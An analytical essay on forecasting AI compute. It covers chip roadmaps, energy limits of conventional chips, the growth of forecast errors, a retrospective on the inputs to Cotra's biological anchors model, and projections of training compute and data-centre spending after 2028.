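Chipmakers and their suppliers have to agree years in advance on what they will build. One essayist had heard that a technology takes about 15 years to get from research into production, which would explain why industry roadmaps extend that far ahead. Roadmaps can describe technologies that already exist in a laboratory, but they can't predict whether those technologies will be cheap enough to manufacture.

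Earlier roadmaps have a mixed record. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reported on the 2015 edition of the main international roadmap, which predicted that making transistors smaller would no longer be economical by 2021 and that manufacturers would then increase density by stacking them. In 2026 the industry still plans to make transistors slightly smaller and doesn't expect to stack them in production until the 2030s.

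*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes how the roadmap wrongly predicted in the early 2000s that leakage, the power transistors lose while idle, would dominate processors' power use by the end of the decade. Leakage was a real problem, but the roadmap did not account for a new shape of transistor, later adopted by manufacturers, that leaks far less. A 2014 study put leakage at under 2% of a processor's energy use.

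That roadmap's successor is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. Its 2022 edition projected that the spacing between transistor gates, which switch the current on and off, would fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. The newest detailed plan comes from imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the leading manufacturers. The table gives its projections as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Designers build processors from standard blocks called cells, so gate spacing multiplied by cell height is a rough measure of the area a piece of logic needs.

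| Generation | Expected year | Gate spacing (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density compared with N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | current | 48 | 132 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

The generations are named after nominal sizes (A3 stands for three ångströms, or 0.3 nanometres), but *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* explains that the names are marketing and stopped matching real dimensions years ago. From A7 onwards, most of the improvement comes from stacking the two kinds of transistor that a circuit needs instead of placing them side by side.

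On these figures, density rises about 3.2-fold in 12 years, doubling roughly every seven years. If it kept doubling every 2.5 years, it would rise 28-fold over the same period. The table leaves out gains from stacking whole chips, which imec also expects, although stacked chips are harder to cool. So the plan doesn't rule out faster growth in performance, but imec evidently doesn't expect density, the most reliable trend in computing, to keep rising at its old rate.

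Roadmap dates also change. PC Gamer reported on an earlier imec roadmap that put the 0.2-nanometre generation in 2039. The new roadmap reaches 0.3 nanometres in 2038, and at its pace of one generation every two to three years, 0.2 nanometres would follow in 2040 or 2041.

Even an accurate roadmap for transistor density would not predict prices. Constantin cites industry estimates that the cost of each transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since increased. Yet Epoch AI found that GPUs kept getting cheaper per FLOP through 2021. Either the cost estimates are too high or other improvements offset the rising cost of transistors, and we can't tell which from a density roadmap.

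### How much energy does a conventional chip need?

Ho and colleagues also estimated a physical limit, the largest number of operations a conventional chip could ever perform per joule. They considered the two largest uses of energy, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches per operation) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

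Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. A transistor needs considerably more to work reliably, and the researchers used a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. They assumed that a 4-bit operation takes between 30 and 3,000 switches. The low figure comes from an efficient multiplier in which only a tenth of the transistors switch at a time, and the high one allows for control circuits and other overhead. For the wires, they considered how much energy could be saved through better insulating materials, shorter distances and lower voltages. They then repeatedly drew values from all these ranges and combined them.

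The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100, which performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, Ho and colleagues assumed that multiplying numbers four times as long takes 16 times as much energy. On that assumption, efficiency could improve 207-fold over the H100. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the improvement could easily be as small as 40-fold or as large as 1,000-fold.

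At Rahman's rate of 40% a year, a 207-fold improvement takes about 16 years. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the limit in 2038. Raising or lowering the limit by one standard deviation moves that date five years later or earlier. If efficiency doubles only every 2.7 years, a rate Ho and colleagues cite for GPUs using 32-bit numbers, chips would reach the limit around 2043.

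The ceiling on price-performance is further away, because electricity is still a small part of the cost. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If chips reached the energy limit and were free, a dollar of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour would buy about 10²² 16-bit operations. Today's H100, running constantly for five years, delivers about 5 × 10¹⁸ per dollar, so the ceiling is some 2,000 times higher. Price-performance would reach it in the early 2040s if it grew by 49% a year, or around 2050 at the slower rate Epoch AI found for all GPUs. Since chips will not be free, progress would have to slow before then.

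This ceiling applies only to conventional chips. Ho and colleagues left out computing with light, analogue circuits, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible computing, which would recover much of the energy that ordinary transistors lose as heat. Any of these might exceed the limit. Constantin estimates that replacing transistors with something else could speed up computation by 5 to 1,000 times, but says it might not happen at all. A forecast for 2050 has to account for a possible replacement, but we can't estimate its probability from trends or roadmaps for conventional chips.

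### How quickly do forecast errors grow?

All of these methods depend on a judgement about whether past trends will continue. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tests how often they do, using cost data for 53 technologies, including transistors, DRAM, solar panels, chemicals and beer. For various past dates, it forecasts costs from the data available at the time and compares the forecasts with what happened.

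Their model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate instead of cancelling out. To forecast, one takes the average yearly change over the past m years and extends it for τ years. The expected squared error is then

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The term τ comes from future shocks, which would make the forecast uncertain even if its author knew the true average rate. The term τ²/m comes from not knowing that rate. An error in the estimated rate repeats every year, so it matters little at first and dominates once the forecast looks further ahead than the data look back.

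Suppose somebody forecasts GPU prices from 15 yearly changes (m = 15), about as many as Epoch AI's data from 2006 to 2021 provide. Then τ + τ²/m is 6.7 for a five-year forecast, 16.7 for ten years and 66.7 for 25 years. The variance of a 25-year forecast is therefore four times that of a ten-year forecast and ten times that of a five-year one.

The formula also needs a value for K. Farmer and Lafond found 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM, measured in natural logarithms. They did not study GPUs, but they noticed that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. Their fitted relationship gives a K of 0.23 for a technology improving at the rate Epoch AI found for all GPUs. The table uses 0.24.

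In the real data, a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another, which made squared errors about twice as large as the simple formula predicts. The third column corrects for this using a longer formula from Farmer and Lafond. An error factor of 4.1 means that the actual price-performance will typically lie between the forecast divided by 4.1 and the forecast multiplied by 4.1.

| Years ahead | Typical error factor, simple formula | Typical error factor, with correlated shocks | Expected gain if price-performance doubles every 2.46 years |
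|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4-fold |
| 10 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 17-fold |
| 25 | 8.3 | 17.5 | 1,100-fold |

Each of these ranges has roughly a two-thirds chance of containing the actual gain. A 95% range for 25 years ahead would be much wider, from about a 4-fold gain to more than a 300,000-fold gain. It would cover most of the historical rates in the earlier table, as well as a future in which progress almost stops around 2030.

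Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts only up to 20 years ahead, so the last row goes beyond their evidence. They also found signs that progress more than 11 years ahead was slightly slower than forecast, although they had less data for those horizons. Several of their 53 technologies had trends that broke, so their errors include the effects of such breaks. But few of the 53 were approaching a known physical limit as transistors are, and the formula can't account for such a limit.

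Adding production data hardly improves forecasts. *Wright's law* holds that costs fall with the total number of units ever made, not with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on production with forecasts based on time and found that the production-based ones were only slightly more accurate. When one method made a large error, the other usually made one in the same direction.

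Nothing in the formula changes abruptly at ten years or at 2030. The essayist was right that dates become vague, since the typical error 25 years ahead equals about ten years of progress at the 2.46-year doubling rate. But the forecast is still informative, because the expected gain grows faster than the typical error. It can't settle disagreements between informed people, though. Cotra and the superforecasters differed by 1.9 orders of magnitude on price-performance in 2050, and the typical error of a 25-year extrapolation is 1.2 orders of magnitude.

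## Did getting hardware right help earlier forecasts?

Cotra's 2020 forecast was close to right about how fast computation would become cheaper, but its median date for transformative AI, about 2050, now looks roughly twenty years too late. The blogger Scott Alexander tried to explain the error in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). Much of his evidence came from John Crox, whose *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) put newer data into Davidson's related model.

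Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can score Cotra's predicted date yet, but her inputs are easier to check. Alexander compared the date with current opinion, which he said ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

### How Cotra's inputs fared

Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and that price-performance would never exceed 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. Most of the later figures in the table come from Epoch AI.

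| Input | Cotra in 2020 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ (already in 2023) |
| Yearly growth in FLOP per dollar | 32% | 35% to 60% |
| Largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | about $400 million (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 41% after 2025 | about 150% up to 2025 |
| Yearly algorithmic progress | about 30% | about 200% |

Cotra's largest hardware error was the starting level, which was ten times lower than the Epoch AI estimate that Hadshar cites in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*. Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model still used 4 × 10¹⁷, so the size of the error depends on which chips and number formats one counts. Cotra had already raised her figure to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2022, for three reasons that Hadshar lists. She had used the V100, an older NVIDIA chip, and its successor was two to three times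 as powerful. Large companies paid between a third and a half of the rental price she had assumed. And developers now used about half of a chip's theoretical speed in training, up from a third. All three corrections concern chips and contracts that already existed, so a better hardware roadmap for 2040 would not have led to them.

On spending, Cotra expected a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run a year later. To get from there to $1 billion in 2025, spending would have to multiply by between two and three each year, and Crox estimates that it actually multiplied by about 2.5. Her dollar figures were somewhat high, but Alexander is right to credit her with more or less predicting the boom in data centres. The much lower growth rate in the table, 41%, is her forecast for the years after 2025, which have hardly begun.

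Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress rested mainly on one study of image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown had retrained six models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative models, with one halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can directly optimise for a narrow, well-defined benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model.

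That adjustment went the wrong way, but it explains less than half of the error. Halving every 16 months is progress of 68% a year, still far below 200%. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and he says measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements, and hard ones.

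### Which errors moved the date?

In Alexander's comparison, the computation used in training grew 3.6-fold a year and better algorithms made each operation go three times as far, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold. If price-performance grew 1.4-fold, hardware's share of the growth was

log 1.4 ÷ log 10.7 = 0.146 ÷ 1.029 ≈ 14%.

Algorithms contributed about 46%. Another 40% came from higher spending and from longer training runs, which Cotra had left out. Across Crox's full range for hardware, 35% to 60% a year, hardware's share is between 13% and 20%.

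The estimate for algorithms is the least certain part of this split. In his most conservative scenario, Crox assumed that algorithms improve by only 50% a year, to allow for critics who think Epoch AI's method overstates their progress. That would put hardware's share at 20%. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* discusses much faster rates, including a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in cost, which would reduce hardware's share to 8% or less. Such estimates may be too high, because developers of later models are more likely to have trained them with the benchmarks in mind.

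Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute. This looks like a mistake, since 3.6 is his own figure for the measured growth in training compute. Cotra's inputs multiply to about 2.5, and Crox gives the same figure for Davidson's model. The true forecast error, about 0.64 orders of magnitude a year, was therefore larger than Alexander's comparison suggests. Algorithms account for 56% of the error, spending and longer runs for 40%, and hardware growth for 4%.

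The next table corrects Cotra's inputs one at a time to show how each error changed the forecast date. It uses her medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and assumes constant growth with no ceilings.

| Corrected input | Crossing year |
|---|---|
| None | 2045 |
| Hardware growth (1.4-fold a year) | 2044 |
| Price-performance in 2025 (ten times higher) | 2043 |
| Growth in spending and length of runs (2.6-fold a year) | 2037 |
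| Algorithmic progress (threefold a year) | 2036 |
| All four | 2032 |

A perfect forecast of hardware growth would have made the predicted date about a year more accurate, and even the tenfold error in the starting level accounted for less than three years of error. The spending row is unrealistic, because at that rate the largest training run in 2037 would cost over $90 trillion. With only the algorithmic rate corrected, the largest run would cost about $40 billion when supply reached the requirement. That supports Alexander's claim that correcting this one parameter would have brought the forecast close to current estimates.

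Crox's experiment with Davidson's model gave a less clear result. The model, which Open Philanthropy published, simulates research on software and hardware together with rising investment. Its original forecast was that AI would be able to automate the whole economy around 2040. When Crox updated only the growth rates, the date moved to late 2034. Lowering only the compute requirement, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, moved it to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028, or about 2030 once Crox allowed for growth to slow and averaged over several scenarios.

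Much of the change to 2030 came from the lower requirement, although Alexander presents the date as the result of using Epoch AI's numbers. Crox derived that requirement from a guess that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He then used Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute it would take to get from there to 100%. He calls this the more debatable of his two changes and admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with data. The corrected growth rates moved the forecast by five or six years, and hardware was a small part of that correction.

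### What happens with more pessimistic inputs?

Hadshar's experiment with the superforecasters went in the other direction. Their median inputs moved Cotra's median date to about 2090. The optimistic ends of their 90% ranges gave about 2065, and the pessimistic ends gave a date after 2100.

The superforecasters expected slower hardware progress (prices halving every 4.1 years) and far lower spending ($35 million in 2024, doubling every 8.4 years). Hadshar doesn't say how many years of delay each caused.

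A rough reconstruction can separate them. It again uses the medium-horizon anchor and Cotra's 2020 inputs, but now caps spending at 1% of US GDP and algorithmic improvement at three orders of magnitude. It assumes GDP was $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year.

| Inputs taken from the superforecasters | Crossing year |
|---|---|
| None | 2047 |
| Algorithms only | 2044 |
| Hardware only | 2051 |
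| Spending only | 2066 |
| Hardware and spending | 2081 |
| All three | 2081 |

The total delay is 34 years, fairly close to the 40 in Hadshar's full calculation. Spending alone causes 19 years of delay and hardware alone only four, but the effects interact. Once spending is as low as the superforecasters expected, slower hardware progress adds another 15 years, because supply is still far below what is required and little else is growing. With the fast growth measured in recent years and no ceilings, the same hardware inputs would add about four months.

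So a four-decade delay is possible in Cotra's model, but only with a spending forecast that proved too low almost immediately. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in 2022, the year the superforecasters made their forecast, which was already more than their median for 2024. One of Hadshar's readers noted that even their 95th percentile for 2030 was $250 million. GPT-4.5's training cost had passed that by 2025. Another reader pointed out in the superforecasters' defence that they had answered before the release of ChatGPT and before Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI.

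The tournament forecasters' hardware forecast was also too low. They expected 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2024, when Epoch AI's estimate was already six times higher and outside their 90% range. Some of that gap arose because the tournament used retail prices. In 2023, Hadshar largely disregarded the forecasters' views on spending and chose a hardware trend near their most optimistic one. With those and other adjustments, Cotra's model gave a 53% chance that enough computation would be affordable by 2050, slightly higher than with her own inputs.

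### Was the forecast just Moore's law?

Another blogger, nostalgebraist, objected that Cotra's elaborate model depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, somebody will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to repeat all of animal evolution.

Alexander never fully understood this objection. He replied that Cotra's model does assume Moore's law will last long enough, but it also assumes that no meteor will hit the Earth. Given such assumptions, he argued, the model is useful for calculating a date. He added that transformative AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so Moore's law ended up mattering little.

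The comparison with a meteor is weak, because the model calculates its dates partly from the rate of hardware progress. Cotra let price-performance rise from 4 × 10¹⁷ to as much as 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, a gain of 6.4 orders of magnitude. Under her ceilings, spending could add about 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2100, and algorithms between two and five, depending on the anchor. Hardware was therefore the largest source of growth over the century. If price-performance had stopped improving in 2025, spending and algorithms together would have added only about 6.3 orders of magnitude by 2100 for the medium-horizon anchor, which needs 7.9, so supply would not have reached the requirement this century.

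Nostalgebraist was right about the late part of Cotra's distribution, because her 78% chance by 2100 depended heavily on decades of further hardware progress. Alexander's reply concerns a much earlier date, when faster algorithms and higher spending have closed most of the gap before hardware could contribute much. His reply depends on his expectation that transformative AI is near, so someone who doubts that has no reason to accept that Moore's law hardly matters.

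Nostalgebraist also warned readers about the algorithmic forecast, which rested on a single paper about image classifiers and which Cotra said she had spent the least time on. He mentioned it only to reinforce his case about Moore's law, but Alexander notes that algorithmic progress turned out to be the parameter that mattered most.

### Would ranges have helped?

Matthew Barnett criticised Cotra in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* for using single values for her supply inputs. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, later made the same criticism and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. Alexander thinks that if Cotra had used ranges, a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial.

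Using ranges for the inputs would have helped somewhat. In 2020, an analyst could have defended any halving time from two to four years for the price of computation. With constant growth and the medium-horizon anchor, that range moves the crossing year from 2044 to 2048. For algorithms, the studies Cotra consulted gave halving times of 13 to 36 months, which moves the crossing year from 2039 to 2046. The analyst could have seen from this that algorithms deserved more attention than hardware. But threefold yearly progress means a halving time of under eight months, so a range based on those studies would still have missed the truth. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* used distributions for its inputs, though it also had three more years of data.

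Barnett expected the corrected forecast to be later as well as less certain. He thought price-performance would keep doubling every three to four years, as it had in the previous decade, or more slowly. Cotra had looked at the same slowdown but gave some weight to the faster, longer-running trend before it and to the strong performance of NVIDIA's newest chip. Barnett found the first reason weak and the second particularly weak. The evidence so far favours Cotra, since Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.46 years for GPUs up to 2021 and 1.7 years for the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. Her better hardware forecast made little difference to how well she predicted the date.

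### The requirement remains untested

All these corrections take Cotra's compute requirement as given. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that estimating it was the hard part of the problem and that she got it seriously wrong. If so, correcting her rate of algorithmic progress would make her forecast look good partly by accident.

The essay compares her method with a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses in the hope that their errors partly cancel. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of less than five. But this fails when one guess has no connection to reality, however careful the others are. The essay's example is the evolution anchor, where nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out and that keeping only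 the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the median. So the median is robust to the choice of anchors, but the medium-horizon anchor could still be wrong.

Alexander also draws evidence from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. When he wrote, the best systems were close to completing one-day tasks, and he concluded that this ruled out the anchor for horizons of seconds. But Cotra's horizon is the time before a model in training receives useful feedback. A model could learn from feedback that arrives within seconds and later carry out tasks that take days, so METR's measurements provide little evidence about which of her anchors is right.

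The two essays also disagree about test-time compute, which means letting a model do more computation while it answers a question. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* attributes much of the recent acceleration to it. The essay estimates that OpenAI used at most about ten times more training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used a hundred times more than the last. Alexander considers the effect of test-time compute too small to matter over the twelve orders of magnitude that Cotra's forecast had to cover. A reader of the reply partly agreed with him, arguing that test-time compute had provided about two years of progress cheaply but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. If it matters more than Alexander thinks, training compute is a poorer guide to ability than Cotra assumed, and accurate chip prices would be less useful for forecasting.

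### A longer test

Cotra's forecast is a single case, and so far it can be checked against only about six years of hardware progress. She considered her price forecast plausible until about 2040 and much less reliable after that. Her success is therefore weak evidence about hardware predictions more than ten years ahead.

An older forecast comes closer to a long-range test. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the trend in computing power with an estimate of how many operations per second the human brain performs, and predicted human-level AI for 2010, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). That date was 22 years away, and it passed without human-level AI. Even exact knowledge of how fast computers would be in 2010 would have left a large gap in his method, which estimated what it takes to run a mind and left out the computation needed to train one. (By 1999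 he had moved his date to 2040.)

Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same general method around 2000 and each arrived at the late 2020s. Their dates may prove more accurate than Cotra's median, but not because of better hardware figures, since Cotra had two more decades of hardware data and was the only one of the four to estimate the cost of training.

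## What drives progress once spending stops growing quickly?

The evidence that hardware mattered little to Cotra's date comes from years in which companies could multiply their spending on training, which they can't do indefinitely. Once they reach a spending ceiling, growth in training compute has to come mainly from cheaper hardware. If the compute requirement is still out of reach by then, a case the essayist's dilemma left out, the wait depends on how fast hardware and algorithms improve.

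### Repeating six years of growth

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) works through this case for training systems, meaning all the chips and equipment a company uses for one large training run. The last row of the table shows his projection.

| Year | Training system | FLOP per second | Cost | FLOP in one training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | not given | 2 × 10²⁵ |
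| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | Continuation of the trend | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |

Between 2022 and 2026 the speed of these systems rises about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4 a year, and higher spending accounts for the rest. Nesov took a yearly hardware gain of 1.39 from Epoch AI and got nearly the same figure from his own prices, since 10¹⁵ FLOP per second cost about $45,000 with H100 chips and $22,000 with Blackwell chips two years later. The cost of a system grows 2.35-fold a year, reaching $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the first sum was borderline plausible and that nobody would spend the second unless AI had become much more capable by then.

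Once spending is flat, growth falls from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, or from 0.55 to 0.15 orders of magnitude. The 2028 system would be about 2,000 times as fast as the one that trained GPT-4. To gain another factor of 2,000 from price-performance alone would take

log₁₀ 2,000 ÷ log₁₀ 1.4 = 3.30 ÷ 0.146 ≈ 22.6 years.

So the growth of 2022 to 2028 would repeat itself by about 2050.

Even that may be optimistic, because another 2,000-fold gain after 2028 would take conventional chips past the physical limit that Ho and colleagues estimated. Text is also running out. Nesov calculated that the best use of the 2028 system could require 1,400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the largest disclosed datasets contained about 40 trillion. Developers can reuse text several times, but each repetition helps less. A FLOP in the 2040s might therefore add less ability than one does now.

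Nesov said he couldn't rule this out if AI failed to become a transformative commercial success before the end of the decade, but he did not particularly expect any of it to happen.

### Counting chips instead of dollars

A commenter on Nesov's essay thought he had overstated the slowdown. To keep chip designers' profits out of the calculation, the commenter counted chips:

training compute = FLOP per second per mm² of chip × area of AI chips produced × share used in one training run × training time.

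Over the following three years, the commenter expected efficiency to grow by a factor of 1.35 a year, production by 1.65 and the share by 1.5, with no change in training time. These multiply to about 3.3, close to Nesov's 3.55. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) uses the same three rates.

Two of them can't last. A company's share can't exceed the whole supply, and production has grown quickly partly because AI chips could take over factory capacity that already existed. Dean estimated that in 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips. The bottlenecks so far have been memory and packaging, the step that joins chips and memory. Dean expected that after 2027 a shortage of factory capacity would slow production growth to about 1.25-fold a year.

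The commenter's own guess was that, in the long run, production would grow 1.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.2-fold, or 1.56-fold together. At that rate, another factor of 2,000 would take 17 years instead of 22.

The commenter attributed part of the difference to NVIDIA's profit margins. If spending stopped growing, NVIDIA would face more pressure to cut its prices, and Nesov's method seemed to assume that it wouldn't. Nesov replied that price cuts would bring only a one-time, fairly small saving. He estimated that an H100 system cost about $49,000 per chip, including networking and buildings. If 90% of the server price were profit, removing that profit would lower the total by about 60%, so the same money would buy 2.5 times as much computation. That would save 2.8 years out of 22. If the price cuts came before 2029, they would speed up growth in this decade and make the later slowdown look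 sharper.

In a later exchange, another estimate included a fourfold gain from falling margins by 2045. That gain would require profit to be three quarters of a data centre's cost. Nesov put NVIDIA's margin at about one quarter, and removing it would save less than a year. Falling margins can't sustain the trend for long on either of his estimates.

Nesov accepted that his assumption of flat spending was too strict. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the largest technology companies could each afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. By analogy, he tripled the spending of the late 2020s and assumed a company could put two years' budget into one system, which gives an $840 billion system in 2050. Spending then grows about 1.1-fold a year and training compute about 1.55-fold, so the second factor of 2,000 arrives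 around 2045. The commenter agreed that this matched the estimate based on chips.

However, the two estimates agree only on the total. If production grows 1.3-fold a year while spending grows 1.1-fold, the cost of a system per square millimetre of chip has to fall by about 15% a year, or 17-fold over 17 years, which is far more than lower margins could provide. Nesov thought the cost per unit of area probably wouldn't fall at all, because manufacturing is getting more complicated. He relied instead on the historical trend in price-performance, and doubted that anyone could reconstruct it from individual causes so far ahead.

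Another reader asked why hardware should keep improving once spending was flat. Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, and each further improvement seems to need more research than the last. Nesov answered that new chip technology takes many years to reach production, so this decade's spending might still be improving hardware in the 2030s. He also said that he wasn't confident in his 1.4-fold rate and meant it as a starting point for discussion. If the reader is right, a spending ceiling would also slow hardware progress, and extrapolating price-performance from the boom years would overestimate progress in the 2030s.

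### Larger systems take longer to build

Spending growth could slow before anyone runs out of money, because larger projects take longer. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing its product. A laboratory can rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a new data centre takes one to two years. Spending of around $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build.

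Longer lead times matter because investors don't know what the returns will be. They prefer to see the results of one expansion before paying for the next, so every added year of construction delays the next decision. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing equipment when Epoch AI made the estimate, and that stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. Simply extrapolating that growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times delay it to about 2035.

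This delay makes the hardware of the 2030s relevant to the forecast again. A trillion dollars buys 5.4 times as much computation in 2035 as in 2030 if price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, and 2.5 times as much if it improves 1.2-fold a year.

Epoch AI mentions several reasons why the delay might be shorter. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while such projects typically take one to two years. Governments could speed up construction, and investors might find ways to judge the returns before a product is on sale. The estimate also concerns a laboratory's total computing power, and training runs can grow faster than that total for a year or two if the laboratory gives them a larger share.

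So far, OpenAI's spending has sped up rather than slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the company's president said it would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The estimate could still be right, because the longest delays apply to projects several times larger.

### How close was the ceiling in late 2026?

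Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, most of it on data centres and their equipment. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that this was 84% more than a year earlier and that the four companies expected to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the market research firm TrendForce expects capital spending by nine American and Chinese companies to rise by 106% to $957 billion in 2026 and by another 60% to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027.

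These sums are larger than people expected in 2025. Dean had forecast $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. By May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that spending would approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion before the end of 2026. Nesov had written that the largest companies could each afford about $80 billion a year, but Amazon alone expected to spend about $220 billion in 2026 (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). A $140 billion training system now looks affordable, but a $770 billion system would take about half of what all nine companies together are expected to spend in 2027 on all their customers and products.

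Much of the future spending is already under contract. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have disclosed commitments of $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, according to a Bloomberg count reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Some leases run for 30 years and some purchases are unrelated to data centres, so the total doesn't show how much the companies will spend on AI in any one year. But the commitments do make a sudden stop in spending before 2028 less likely.

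But the companies are running out of spare cash. Free cash flow is what a company has left after paying its running costs and capital spending. For Fitzgerald's four companies, it came to $62 billion over twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the latest quarter it was negative for all of them except Microsoft. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow across the six largest cloud companies in both 2026 and 2027, with debt and leases paying for more of the expansion. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, but Chittum notes that revenue and earnings had also disappointed investors, so we can't attribute the whole fall to spending.

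Leading laboratories can keep expanding their computing power for a while even if growth in total spending slows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep quadrupling, they would need the industry's capital spending to more than double every year. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of world output.

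Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. By Cotra's definition, AI that did so would already be transformative or close to it. A hardware forecast for 2045 therefore helps predict the arrival of transformative AI only in scenarios where AI earns a lot of money but not enough to keep doubling spending.

### Do the machines match the money?

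Nesov's 2026 figure has held up well. His system had the speed of 1.1 million H100s, and Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* projected the same capacity for xAI's Colossus 2 in July 2026. His cost estimate, based on the data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, was slightly low. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives that data centre's cost as $32 billion.

The plans for 2028 fall short of his trend, which implied the equivalent of 15 million H100s. Epoch AI projects that the largest single site at the start of that year, Meta's Hyperion, will have the equivalent of 3.7 million. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the capacity of the largest site would grow about 2.2-fold a year.

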